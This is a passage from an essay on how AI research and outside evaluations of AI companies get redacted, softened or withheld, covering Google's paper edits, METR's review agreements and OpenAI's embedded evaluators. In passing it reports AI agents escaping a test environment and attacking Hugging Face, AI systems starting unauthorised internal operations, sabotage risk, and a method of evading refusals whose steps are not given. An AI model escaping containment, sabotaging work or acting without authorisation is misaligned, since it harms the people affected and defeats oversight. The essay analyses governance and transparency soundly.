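One reader thought the summary was good, but pointed out that this is easier to judge with access to the conversation. The same reader noticed that a sentence stopped halfway through, and Raemon supplied the rest. That gap was obvious because the sentence was unfinished, but nobody reading the summary alone would have noticed a missing paragraph.

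Raemon replied that he had mostly used people's own words, so any distortion probably came from what he chose to include. He encouraged the others to point out anything missing or misrepresented, because he thought a good summary was one that all parties agreed represented them well. This test works well for checking whether a summary is fair to each participant, but poorly for detecting whether they have all agreed to leave something out. Raemon conceded that he couldn't fully reassure anyone who suspected him and Benquo of colluding.

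The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky shows how easily even a careful summary can misstate a position. Ngo first summarised Yudkowsky as saying that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that he was saying they weren't on course to be good enough, not that they never would be. When Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", Yudkowsky objected again, because "will" still made failure sound inevitable. He accepted the sentence only when Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

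Ngo took part in the conversation three days before he wrote the summary, and Yudkowsky was available to correct him. A summariser without those advantages would probably make worse mistakes. MIRI published the drafts and comments along with the transcript, so readers can see what the dispute was about and check the final wording.

A transcript can give an incomplete account of someone's views. Richard Ngo spent much of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky asking questions and said less about his own position, so he wrote a separate account of it. MIRI published this account, with comments, as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Readers who want to know what Ngo believed need both the account and the transcript.

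### Compared with no record at all

The best reply to all these arguments is that a full record may never have been possible. Some people won't talk if everything they say will be published, and others will talk but avoid saying anything interesting. The AI-box gatekeepers might have refused to play if everyone could read how they gave in. If Yudkowsky had been unwilling to name his preferred pivotal act under any conditions, readers were better off with the stand-in he gave than with nothing.

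The case for allowing cuts depends on how many conversations a rule against them would prevent. Suppose ten pairs of researchers would hold a debate if they could cut passages from the published record. Each shortened record is worth 6 to readers, and a full record would be worth 10. If a rule against cuts deterred six of the pairs, readers would get four full records worth 40 in total, instead of ten shortened ones worth 60. If it deterred only two, they would get eight full records worth 80. Conversations that didn't happen are hard to count, and people who want to cut something have a reason to exaggerate the number.

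The reply is strongest when someone would have stayed silent without confidentiality and readers can tell which conclusions depend on the missing material. Yudkowsky's stand-in roughly fits, because he said plainly that he was thinking of something else. The reply is much weaker when the conversation would have happened anyway. A researcher who loses an argument and then asks to cut it can't claim that the debate depended on the cut, although a refusal might make the researcher less willing to debate next time.

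The reply also fails when a partial record is worse than none. In the invented Brightwater exchange, the silent redaction would convince readers that the model had done well, so they would be better off with no page. The AI-box results are less clear. Someone who knows only about the two wins may overestimate how often the AI gets out, but still knows more than someone who thinks it could never happen.

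Confidentiality is harder to defend when people use a private conversation to influence outsiders. In the private draft, Jessicata argued that finding the truth in public matters more when billions of dollars are at stake, because private decisions about the money rely on what people say in public. Raemon was more worried that the money made frank criticism harder, since people would hear it as an attack. Both could be right. But if a group says it has settled a question in private and gives no reasons, outsiders should give that conclusion little more weight than the group's opinion on any other question.

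Raemon tentatively proposed that conversations start in private and that participants expect to publish them unless there is a good reason not to. Any participant could veto publication, and the group could publish an agreed summary instead of the full text. If people used the veto to collude or deceive, the others could ignore it and publish, provided that everyone had accepted this rule at the start.

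The last part may scare off the people who most need confidentiality, because they can't be sure their colleagues will never get angry enough to ignore the veto. The expectation of publishing is easier to defend, because participants can still speak freely at first, but anyone who wants to keep the conversation private has to give a reason.

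## Reputation and commercial secrecy as reasons to cut

People who must justify keeping part of a discussion private often have their own interests to protect. A speaker may fear misquotation or want to shield a colleague, and a company may care about its image or its trade secrets. Some of these interests deserve protection, but protecting each one withholds something different from the reader.

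### What each interest costs the reader

A remark that makes sense in a long conversation may look absurd by itself, so speakers reasonably worry about being misquoted. They can usually address this by adding a sentence of context, which takes no information away from the reader. Cutting the remark hides what the speaker thought, and is harder to justify if the quotation would have been accurate and the speaker merely regrets the remark.

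Third parties have a stronger claim to have material cut than participants do, because they never agreed to appear. In 2020 Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, showed journalists a draft she had written with several Google researchers. She asked them not to name her co-authors at Google because they might suffer for it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised the argument without those names, and readers lost very little. They would lose much more if an editor removed the name of a company that a speaker had accused of hiding a failure, because nobody could then check or answer the accusation.

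An organisation may fairly object to false statements, or to readers mistaking an employee's opinion for its official position. It can deal with both through a correction or a disclaimer. But cuts that remove true but embarrassing findings are the most likely to be material, because readers usually need those findings to judge the organisation.

Protecting trade secrets is also a legitimate reason to cut, since a company has less reason to pay for research if competitors get it for free. Readers lose little when the secret has no bearing on the conclusion. But someone familiar with past reviews of AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what people need to judge a model's risk, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

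Fear of lawsuits falls somewhere between protecting a reputation and protecting secrets. A company's lawyers may want to remove a true statement because a court could treat it as an admission. That is understandable, but the reader loses the same information as if the company had cut the statement to avoid embarrassment.

### Google's changes to the wording

Google already checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets when it added a "sensitive topics" review in 2020. It asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Reuters revealed the review in a report carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020).

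Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to show its technology in a negative light. One was about recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos on YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products.

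The draft raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and lead to political polarisation. The published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Both statements may be true, since a system that can do one can presumably do the other. But readers of the published version had no way to know that a warning had been replaced with something close to an advertisement.

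In a second paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. They still wrote that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so an attentive reader could work out what had happened.

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. In February 2021, co-author Nicholas Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. Reuters saw the email and described it in a report that ARY News published as *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

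Google disputed that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the subject, but had found some legal terms used inaccurately and had edited the paper thoroughly as a result. This explains some of the edits better than others:

| Edit that Carlini said the lawyers required | Would inaccurate legal terms explain it? |
|---|---|
| Delete "breach" | Plausibly, because the word has a legal meaning |
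| Delete "sensitive" | Possibly, because privacy lawyers use the word for particular kinds of data |
| Change "dangers" to "risks" | Hardly |
| Change "concerns" to "considerations" | No |
| Delete references to Google technology | No |
| Delete the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content | Only in part, because lawyers could correct the legal claim and keep the finding |

The last edit is the most serious, but it is uncertain because an earlier Reuters report described a narrower cut. In that account, the authors removed a discussion of how such leaks might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, which matters much less than removing a result because it was a legal opinion by computer scientists.

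Google demanded changes to all three papers but did not block their publication. After the protests, its research managers promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Jeff Dean, who oversaw the division, admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked a colleague to clarify its rules.

### An order to retract

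Google refused to let its researchers publish their draft of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Emily Bender worked on it with several Google employees, including her co-author Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team. The paper argued that large language models use a lot of energy, learn from more text than anyone can check for bias, draw effort away from other research, and can easily fool people.

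Gebru described what happened in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her "it has been decided" that she had to retract the paper within about a week. When she asked who had objected and what she could change, she was told that her manager could read her a confidential document, but that she couldn't know who had written it.

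In a reply to staff, Dean said he and a colleague had made the decision after a review. The authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

The complaint about the deadline is reasonable, although Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it. The complaint about missing research is weaker. MIT Technology Review's reporter found that the draft mentioned work on smaller and cheaper models and on measuring bias, but argued that it wasn't enough. Bender said she was happy to add references, and the conference's reviewers could have asked for them. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that the company had always checked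 his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

Authors can add missing references quickly, so retraction was disproportionate. Google may not have been protecting its image, but by keeping the reviewers' names secret it made that hard to show. Gebru demanded the names, among other conditions, and said she would leave if Google refused. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

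### Papers that appear late or not at all

By 2025, people were complaining less about wording and more about papers they couldn't publish. In April, seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, told the Financial Times that the lab had made publishing harder to protect its lead over competitors, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that certain papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed approval from several people, which gave each of those people a veto.

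In 2023 Google reportedly decided to release AI papers only after using their findings in its products, partly because it thought its published research had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

A six-month delay is a fairly good way to protect a trade secret, since readers still get the paper eventually. But the scientists also said that DeepMind had held back research showing weaker performance by Google's own models and research on the weaknesses of OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding the research on Google's models is hard to defend as protecting a secret, because competitors learn little about how to build a model from the news that it performs badly. There may be a better reason to delay the research on OpenAI's models. If a paper reveals a security flaw, the researchers should give the other company time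 to fix it, but this would normally take weeks or months and wouldn't justify never publishing the paper.

Companies may also lose staff because of such rules. Researchers at Zeki, which studies where AI talent moves, told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind's growing staff losses coincided with the stricter rules, which may have made the company less attractive to people who want to publish. The rules are probably not the whole explanation, because 14% of the people who left in the previous year went to OpenAI, where researchers have similar complaints.

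In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing unwelcome findings, such as those on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two members of its economics team had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a memo that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions, according to Landymore's *Closed Book*.

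The team's head reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes as an expert in damage control. That reporting line would give an economist a good reason to soften a draft before anyone asked, though it doesn't prove interference. Gizmodo doesn't identify any blocked paper or deleted passage, so outsiders can't compare two versions as they could with Google's papers.

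The complaint is more credible because Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a similar one publicly when he left in 2024. He said people reviewed the company's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about.

### Two disputes from 2026

In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of trying to remove a co-author because of his employer. Buckmaster had been studying the mathematics of fluids with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, in what Buckmaster called a purely personal collaboration. OpenAI then told him that it had its own proof on a famous related problem. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck offered to let him write the paper about that proof, provided that Alpöge's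 name didn't appear on it.

OpenAI describes the conversation differently, according to Inc. Russia. It says it offered to publish the results at the same time and to acknowledge that the two mathematicians had reached theirs first. Buckmaster refused the offer as he understood it and published his own account. If he is right, OpenAI wanted to remove a name for a reason unrelated to protecting the person named.

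The other dispute concerned the design of AI models, one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check what the models are doing. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people couldn't see. He says he got permission to discuss his proposal with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and sent him a version without company secrets.

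Greenblatt could judge the argument from that version, but presumably not how close OpenAI was to building such a model, which was the subject of both the secret and the safety concern.

In September OpenAI fired Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into a leak about its models. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three deny sharing secrets with outsiders and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties at all. If he is right, the firings may have suppressed far more discussion than any edit to a document.

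### Accurate findings that people will misread

Sometimes an organisation has good reason to think readers will draw the wrong conclusion from a true result. METR faced this problem in 2025, when it found that experienced software developers worked more slowly if they were allowed to use AI tools. It worried that people would take this to mean AI was useless in general. Many of its own researchers believed AI was improving quickly, and METR had recently published evidence for that.

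METR (2025) explained how it chose the title of its main graph. One option was to emphasise that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The evidence for this was stronger, because the upper end of the confidence interval for the measured effect was near zero but far from what the developers had predicted. The finding also seemed more likely to hold in other settings.

METR decided to put the slowdown in the title anyway. It had measured a real effect, and the result was in tension with its earlier work. If its researchers were wrong about how capable AI was, playing down the slowdown would have hidden evidence of their mistake.

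METR also considered giving the graph the paper's neutral title and letting readers decide what the graph meant. But it expected many people to see only the graph, and thought they would make up a worse summary than its own. So it started with "AI Slows Down Developers" and added details to the title and subtitle, such as the developers' experience and the size of their projects.

Where a publication puts details affects whether readers take them in. An earlier METR paper discussed at length which kinds of task its results covered, but many people still thought the results covered all tasks. METR later wished it had been clearer in places like the blog post, which presumably more people read.

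METR's approach also suits transcripts. Concern that a remark will be misread is a good reason to add a few words next to it, but rarely a good reason to delete it. METR's position was easier than Google's, though, because it doesn't sell AI tools and had no lawyers worried about copyright.

### Why a claim of danger is hard to check

Protecting a company's image or trade secrets sounds more respectable when it is described as safety, though that description isn't necessarily dishonest. In 2023, Google and OpenAI were sharing less research as they competed more fiercely. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever gave a safety reason, saying it made no sense to open-source AI if AGI was going to be "unbelievably potent". He may well have meant it, but a company that cared only about its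 competitors would have kept the same things private, so outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's decision which reason mattered.

A reader can check most claims about an edit. If an editor says that reordering a message makes the conversation clearer, the reader can look at the timestamps and disagree. But a reader can't check a claim that a cut passage was dangerous without seeing the passage, and often the only people who have seen it are those who wanted it cut. An outside evaluator could read it and report on it, but that helps less if the company can also redact the report, as METR said OpenAI had done with some of METR's findings.

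People can also be wrong about their own motive for cutting a passage. Someone who would be embarrassed by it has a reason to judge it dangerous, and nobody else is in a position to dispute that judgment.

The same sentence may also contain both dangerous and embarrassing material. In the invented Brightwater exchange, Falk explained how to get around the model's refusals and then said she wouldn't call the model safe. Brightwater could delete the whole line and truthfully say it contained a hazard. Readers would then lose her verdict too, although only the method was dangerous.

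### Three tests of motive

Three questions can help to separate the motives:

1. Does the cut remove a method or an unwelcome conclusion?
2. Would a general summary carry the same danger?
3. Are equally hazardous but flattering passages left in?

Deleting all of Falk's line would fail the first two tests. It would remove a conclusion as well as a method, and "an evaluator found a way around the refusals" would be much less useful to a criminal than the method. The third test needs a passage where a Brightwater engineer describes an equally dangerous trick that the model resisted. If Brightwater printed that passage in full, danger was probably not its main reason for cutting Falk's line.

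Google's edits to the paper on training data are a good real example because Carlini's email listed them. Google said it made them for legal accuracy, not because of danger, so the second and third questions have to be about inaccurate legal terms.

The edits Carlini listed look bad for Google. They remove a finding, the company's connection to it, and words that expressed worry. None of them removes a method, although a method for extracting personal data from a model is the part somebody could misuse.

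Whether the lawyers cut more than accuracy required depends on which account of the copyright edit is right. If they deleted even "The model reproduced copyrighted text", they did, because that sentence describes what happened without saying whether anyone broke the law. If they deleted only the discussion of copyright and privacy law, they did roughly what Google said.

Nobody outside Google can answer the third question from Carlini's list. Only the full draft would show whether the lawyers also corrected legal terms that made Google look good. Every word swap he mentioned made the paper sound milder, but he was complaining about such changes and had no reason to mention others.

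The tests suggest that Google was protecting its image or avoiding liability with at least some of the edits. But no one could have used these tests with only the published paper. They work here because an author told his colleagues by email what had changed, and Reuters obtained the email.

These tests can also give the wrong answer. A conclusion may itself be dangerous, because a criminal who reads that "this model gives working instructions for a pathogen" learns which model to use. If the secret is a simple idea, or the fact that an experiment worked, even a general summary may reveal everything that matters. In both cases an honest editor would look guilty, and a dishonest editor who knew about the third test could pass it by also cutting a few flattering passages.

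The tests are least useful for the later disputes. When DeepMind holds back a whole paper, readers have no published text to compare with what was withheld. If an economist at OpenAI decides not to study job losses because the paper would never get approval, there is no cut to apply the tests to.

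## Publication rights in outside reviews of AI companies

Outside evaluators can read material that a company withholds from everyone else. But they get access by signing a contract, which also determines what they may publish and who can block publication.

### What each side brings

The company gives the evaluator access to its models, sometimes before their release, and answers the evaluator's questions in confidence. The evaluator contributes expertise and a name that readers trust, and writes the report. The company needs an outside evaluator because it can't credibly review itself, and the evaluator needs the company's help because someone who has seen only the public product can't say much about what happens inside the company.

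A company that shares secrets with an outside evaluator needs some way to keep them from being published. In a footnote to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for writing software, METR called it "very reasonable" for companies to check a report for secrets. But a right broad enough to remove every secret will usually let the company remove some conclusions too, because the evaluator used the secrets to reach them.

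*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good arrangement has to protect the private information of both the company and the evaluator. For instance, an evaluator may not want a company to see its test questions, in case the company trains its next model on them.

Lawyers normally settle the terms before anyone knows what the evaluator will find. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on negotiating the agreements for its 2026 review of four companies. Secrecy also limits what an evaluator's staff can say in conversation. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), new employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews, and people on some sensitive projects keep the details from colleagues.

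Evaluators have no common rules, so each one has to negotiate with the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between the two sides as lopsided.

### Five METR reports compared

METR has published under several different arrangements and has usually told readers what they were.

| Date | Company | Approval right | Known removals | What METR told readers |
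|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Communications and legal staff had to approve the report | Details of OpenAI's assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, context about an interim report | That OpenAI had reviewed the text and the removals hadn't affected the conclusions; an employee listed them later |
| October 2025 | Anthropic (pilot sabotage report) | Publication review under a mutual non-disclosure agreement | None, though METR couldn't print Anthropic's answers to its checklist | That Anthropic had reviewed the text and changed nothing |
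| November 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | Same as for GPT-5 | None listed, though METR printed OpenAI's assurances only in summary | That OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally have blocked some conclusions |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | None over the report, but each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw | Supporting details, not itemised | The terms, and that METR noted only the removals it considered highly relevant |
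| August 2026 | OpenAI (Hugging Face incident) | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Verbatim reasoning extracts beyond a limit of thirty, some numbers, details about a model's training | The terms, the location of many cuts, and that OpenAI's feedback had affected the tone |

### Approval that nobody refused

A communications team looks after a company's reputation, so its power to approve the GPT-5 report should worry readers more than a check by engineers who know which details are secret. Lucas Sato of METR listed the three removals in a LessWrong comment. He said none of them had changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

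The details of OpenAI's assurances are probably the most important of the three things removed. METR asks a company to confirm a checklist of statements, such as that it knows of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and relies on the answers when judging a model's risk. A reader who sees only a summary can't tell whether the company confirmed a statement outright or with conditions.

In the footnote about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, but that they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of OpenAI's check.

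METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, which presumably included the released model's scores. But its risk assessment relied partly on the model's private reasoning and on OpenAI's assurances, so OpenAI could have blocked METR's full account of what the scores meant for safety, even if METR published the scores. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

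A month earlier, Anthropic had argued in a report that two of its Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI takes on its own. It asked METR to comment on the argument and on its planned redactions, which METR assessed using four criteria. Anthropic reviewed METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) before publication, under the same kind of informal understanding. METR printed the questions from its checklist but couldn't print Anthropic's answers.

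Much of the negotiation was over Anthropic's text, not METR's. An earlier version of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version raises three significant and nine minor ones, after Anthropic revised its report to address many of METR's points. As in peer review, this process probably gave readers a better report. But the published review understates how much the two sides disagreed at first, and readers know this only because METR disclosed the earlier numbers.

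METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one.

In all three cases from 2025, METR concluded that the risk was low. A company has little reason to block a report like that, so its decision not to is poor evidence of how it would have handled an unfavorable one.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It wanted to know whether AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating inside those companies without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.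 METR then wrote one public report on all four.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, and it is, because a company could no longer block a conclusion it disliked. But each company still controlled many of the facts behind the conclusion. Suppose Padgett, the evaluator in the invented exchange, worked under these terms. Brightwater couldn't stop him from writing that its model seemed unsafe, but it could remove Falk's account of how the model failed, which would leave him with little to support his opinion.

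Covering four companies together probably helped METR. If one company withheld its facts, METR could still use those from the other three.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It acknowledged the other redactions only in a general statement at the top. These unmarked redactions included "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims. Some of those claims were worrying, so readers saw a weaker case for worry than METR had.

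One week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for their approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. A week gives a company time to catch factual errors and prepare its answer to journalists, but without a veto, it can only try to persuade the reviewer to change the text.

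METR is unusually candid about its incentives. It depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and says this affected its decision to offer them a silent exit. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

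Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary good editing. But if METR was stricter with claims that were unflattering to a company than with equally weak claims that were flattering, the report would be biased towards the companies, even though METR could defend every omission.

The lack of comparisons has a more obvious drawback, because a customer or regulator would like to know which of the four companies has the best safeguards. But if the review had compared them, a company that expected to come last would have had a good reason to leave the review.

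A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This seems right about access, but METR doesn't rely on company fees. Its standard policy is not to take payment for such assessments, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The terms did not keep out all unfavourable findings. METR concluded that AI systems inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but could not make them very hard to stop. Four companies stayed in the project and let METR publish this conclusion alongside their names. This is better evidence that companies tolerate unfavourable findings than the three reassuring reviews of 2025, but it comes only from the companies that stayed.

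### What silent exit does to the evidence

Any company could leave the project silently until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for publication. By then, METR had apparently written its private report on that company. So a company could read METR's assessment before deciding whether to appear in the public report.

In the executive summary, METR names the four participants but doesn't say how many companies it invited or whether any withdrew. It may have invited only these four, or six may have started and two left after reading their private reports. SpaceXAI, which NPR lists among the major AI companies that signed a White House accord on safety in September, isn't one of the four. METR may never have asked it, so readers can't conclude anything from its absence.

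An invented calculation shows how little the four names reveal. Suppose that each company that starts has a 20% chance of leaving, independently of the others. If n companies start, the chance that exactly four remain is

C(n, 4) × 0.8^4 × 0.2^(n − 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose the four companies that stay.

| Companies that started | Chance that exactly four remain |
|---|---|
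| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 7 | 11% |

If each company has a 20% chance of leaving, readers are as likely to see four names when five companies started as when four did. A reader who first thought four, five and six starters equally likely should now think there is a 62% chance that at least one company left. That figure falls to 22% if the chance of leaving is 5%, so it depends heavily on how likely companies are to leave, which outsiders don't know.

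A company with a worrying private report has more reason to leave than one with a reassuring report, so readers may become too optimistic about the industry even if METR is right about all four companies.

Being able to withdraw silently also gives a company more power over redactions. The company can still leave while it is deciding what to release, so if METR contests a cut, the company may withdraw and METR would be unable to tell anyone. This gives the company the same power as a late veto, without the embarrassment of a public withdrawal.

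If one company withdrew from a review of five AI companies, the overall findings could change. The right to withdraw does much less harm in an interview study like the one by Field and colleagues, where a single withdrawal would probably have changed the results very little.

METR could repair most of the damage without naming anyone, by publishing how many companies it invited, how many signed an agreement and how many withdrew. It should also say whether any withdrew after reading a private report.

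Even these numbers might identify a company, because so few companies build the most advanced AI. If METR wrote that five had signed and one had left, journalists would ask the obvious candidates, and those that had never taken part would have good reason to say so.

METR can't keep every withdrawal secret if it also tells readers whenever no company has withdrawn, because readers would soon learn to take a missing announcement to mean that one had. It has to choose between the two before the companies sign, since a company that was promised secrecy when it joined is entitled to it.

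Naming the participants at the start would be a stronger fix. A company could still withdraw, but everyone would know it had. Some companies would presumably refuse to join on these terms, but a refusal would damage the evidence less than a later withdrawal, because a company that hasn't read its private report can only guess what METR will find.

METR tentatively plans a similar assessment in late 2026 and says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

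### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, METR published proposals for how outsiders should investigate such incidents and share their findings. METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

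The next evening, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research began work at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe much narrower terms than METR had proposed. They had seven questions to answer about a period that OpenAI had defined. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

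These limits don't count as redactions, but readers know about them because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms.

OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. They also marked where OpenAI had removed numbers, part of an agent's name, or context about the main model's training and use, each time for intellectual property reasons.

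The paraphrases are a good compromise, since readers can see which passages were paraphrased and still get the content. But wording matters in a report about what AI agents were thinking, and readers can't check whether a paraphrase preserved an agent's doubts.

In 2026, OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and Wijk and colleagues edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, although the stated terms gave OpenAI no right to demand a different tone. In 2025, when OpenAI had the right to approve METR's reports, METR could say that the review hadn't affected their tone. The 2026 edits may well have been improvements, but an evaluator can lose some control over its wording even when the terms don't give that control to the company.

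The investigators also admit they worried that their report might give companies a reason not to invite outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They nevertheless stand by their claims.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that OpenAI had such broad editorial control that nobody should call the report independent in any sense. The commenter thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny, and could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. Another commenter objected to the investigation's narrow scope, and a third pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data.

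The first commenter is right that there was room for pressure, but "in any sense" goes too far. The investigators took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they published a detailed account of serious misbehaviour by its agents. They had considerable independence in reaching their conclusions but very little say in which questions to ask or which evidence to print.

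OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, though readers may assume from the shared date that the two reports confirm each other.

### Terms for embedded evaluators

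In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access". Such access doesn't settle who controls publication, because evaluators could also take on an employee's duty of confidentiality.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for evaluators to have full editorial control in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They also asked companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. Under their proposal, a company could request redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, when they reach unflattering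 conclusions.

Under these conditions, a company couldn't cut something merely because it was non-public, or delay a report by arguing over it indefinitely. But the letter's list might not have prevented the marked cuts to the Hugging Face report described above, since OpenAI's reason for them was intellectual property. The list's effect depends heavily on who decides whether an interest is "critical".

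In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything itself because some information was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse AI. It wanted evaluators to see this information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

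Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The open letter says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with a company they assess. An evaluator with other contracts to lose has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody else can edit it. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

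OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered assessments by METR and three other evaluators, whose tasks and terms differ. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish what it learns. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour.

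Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, published unusually specific terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

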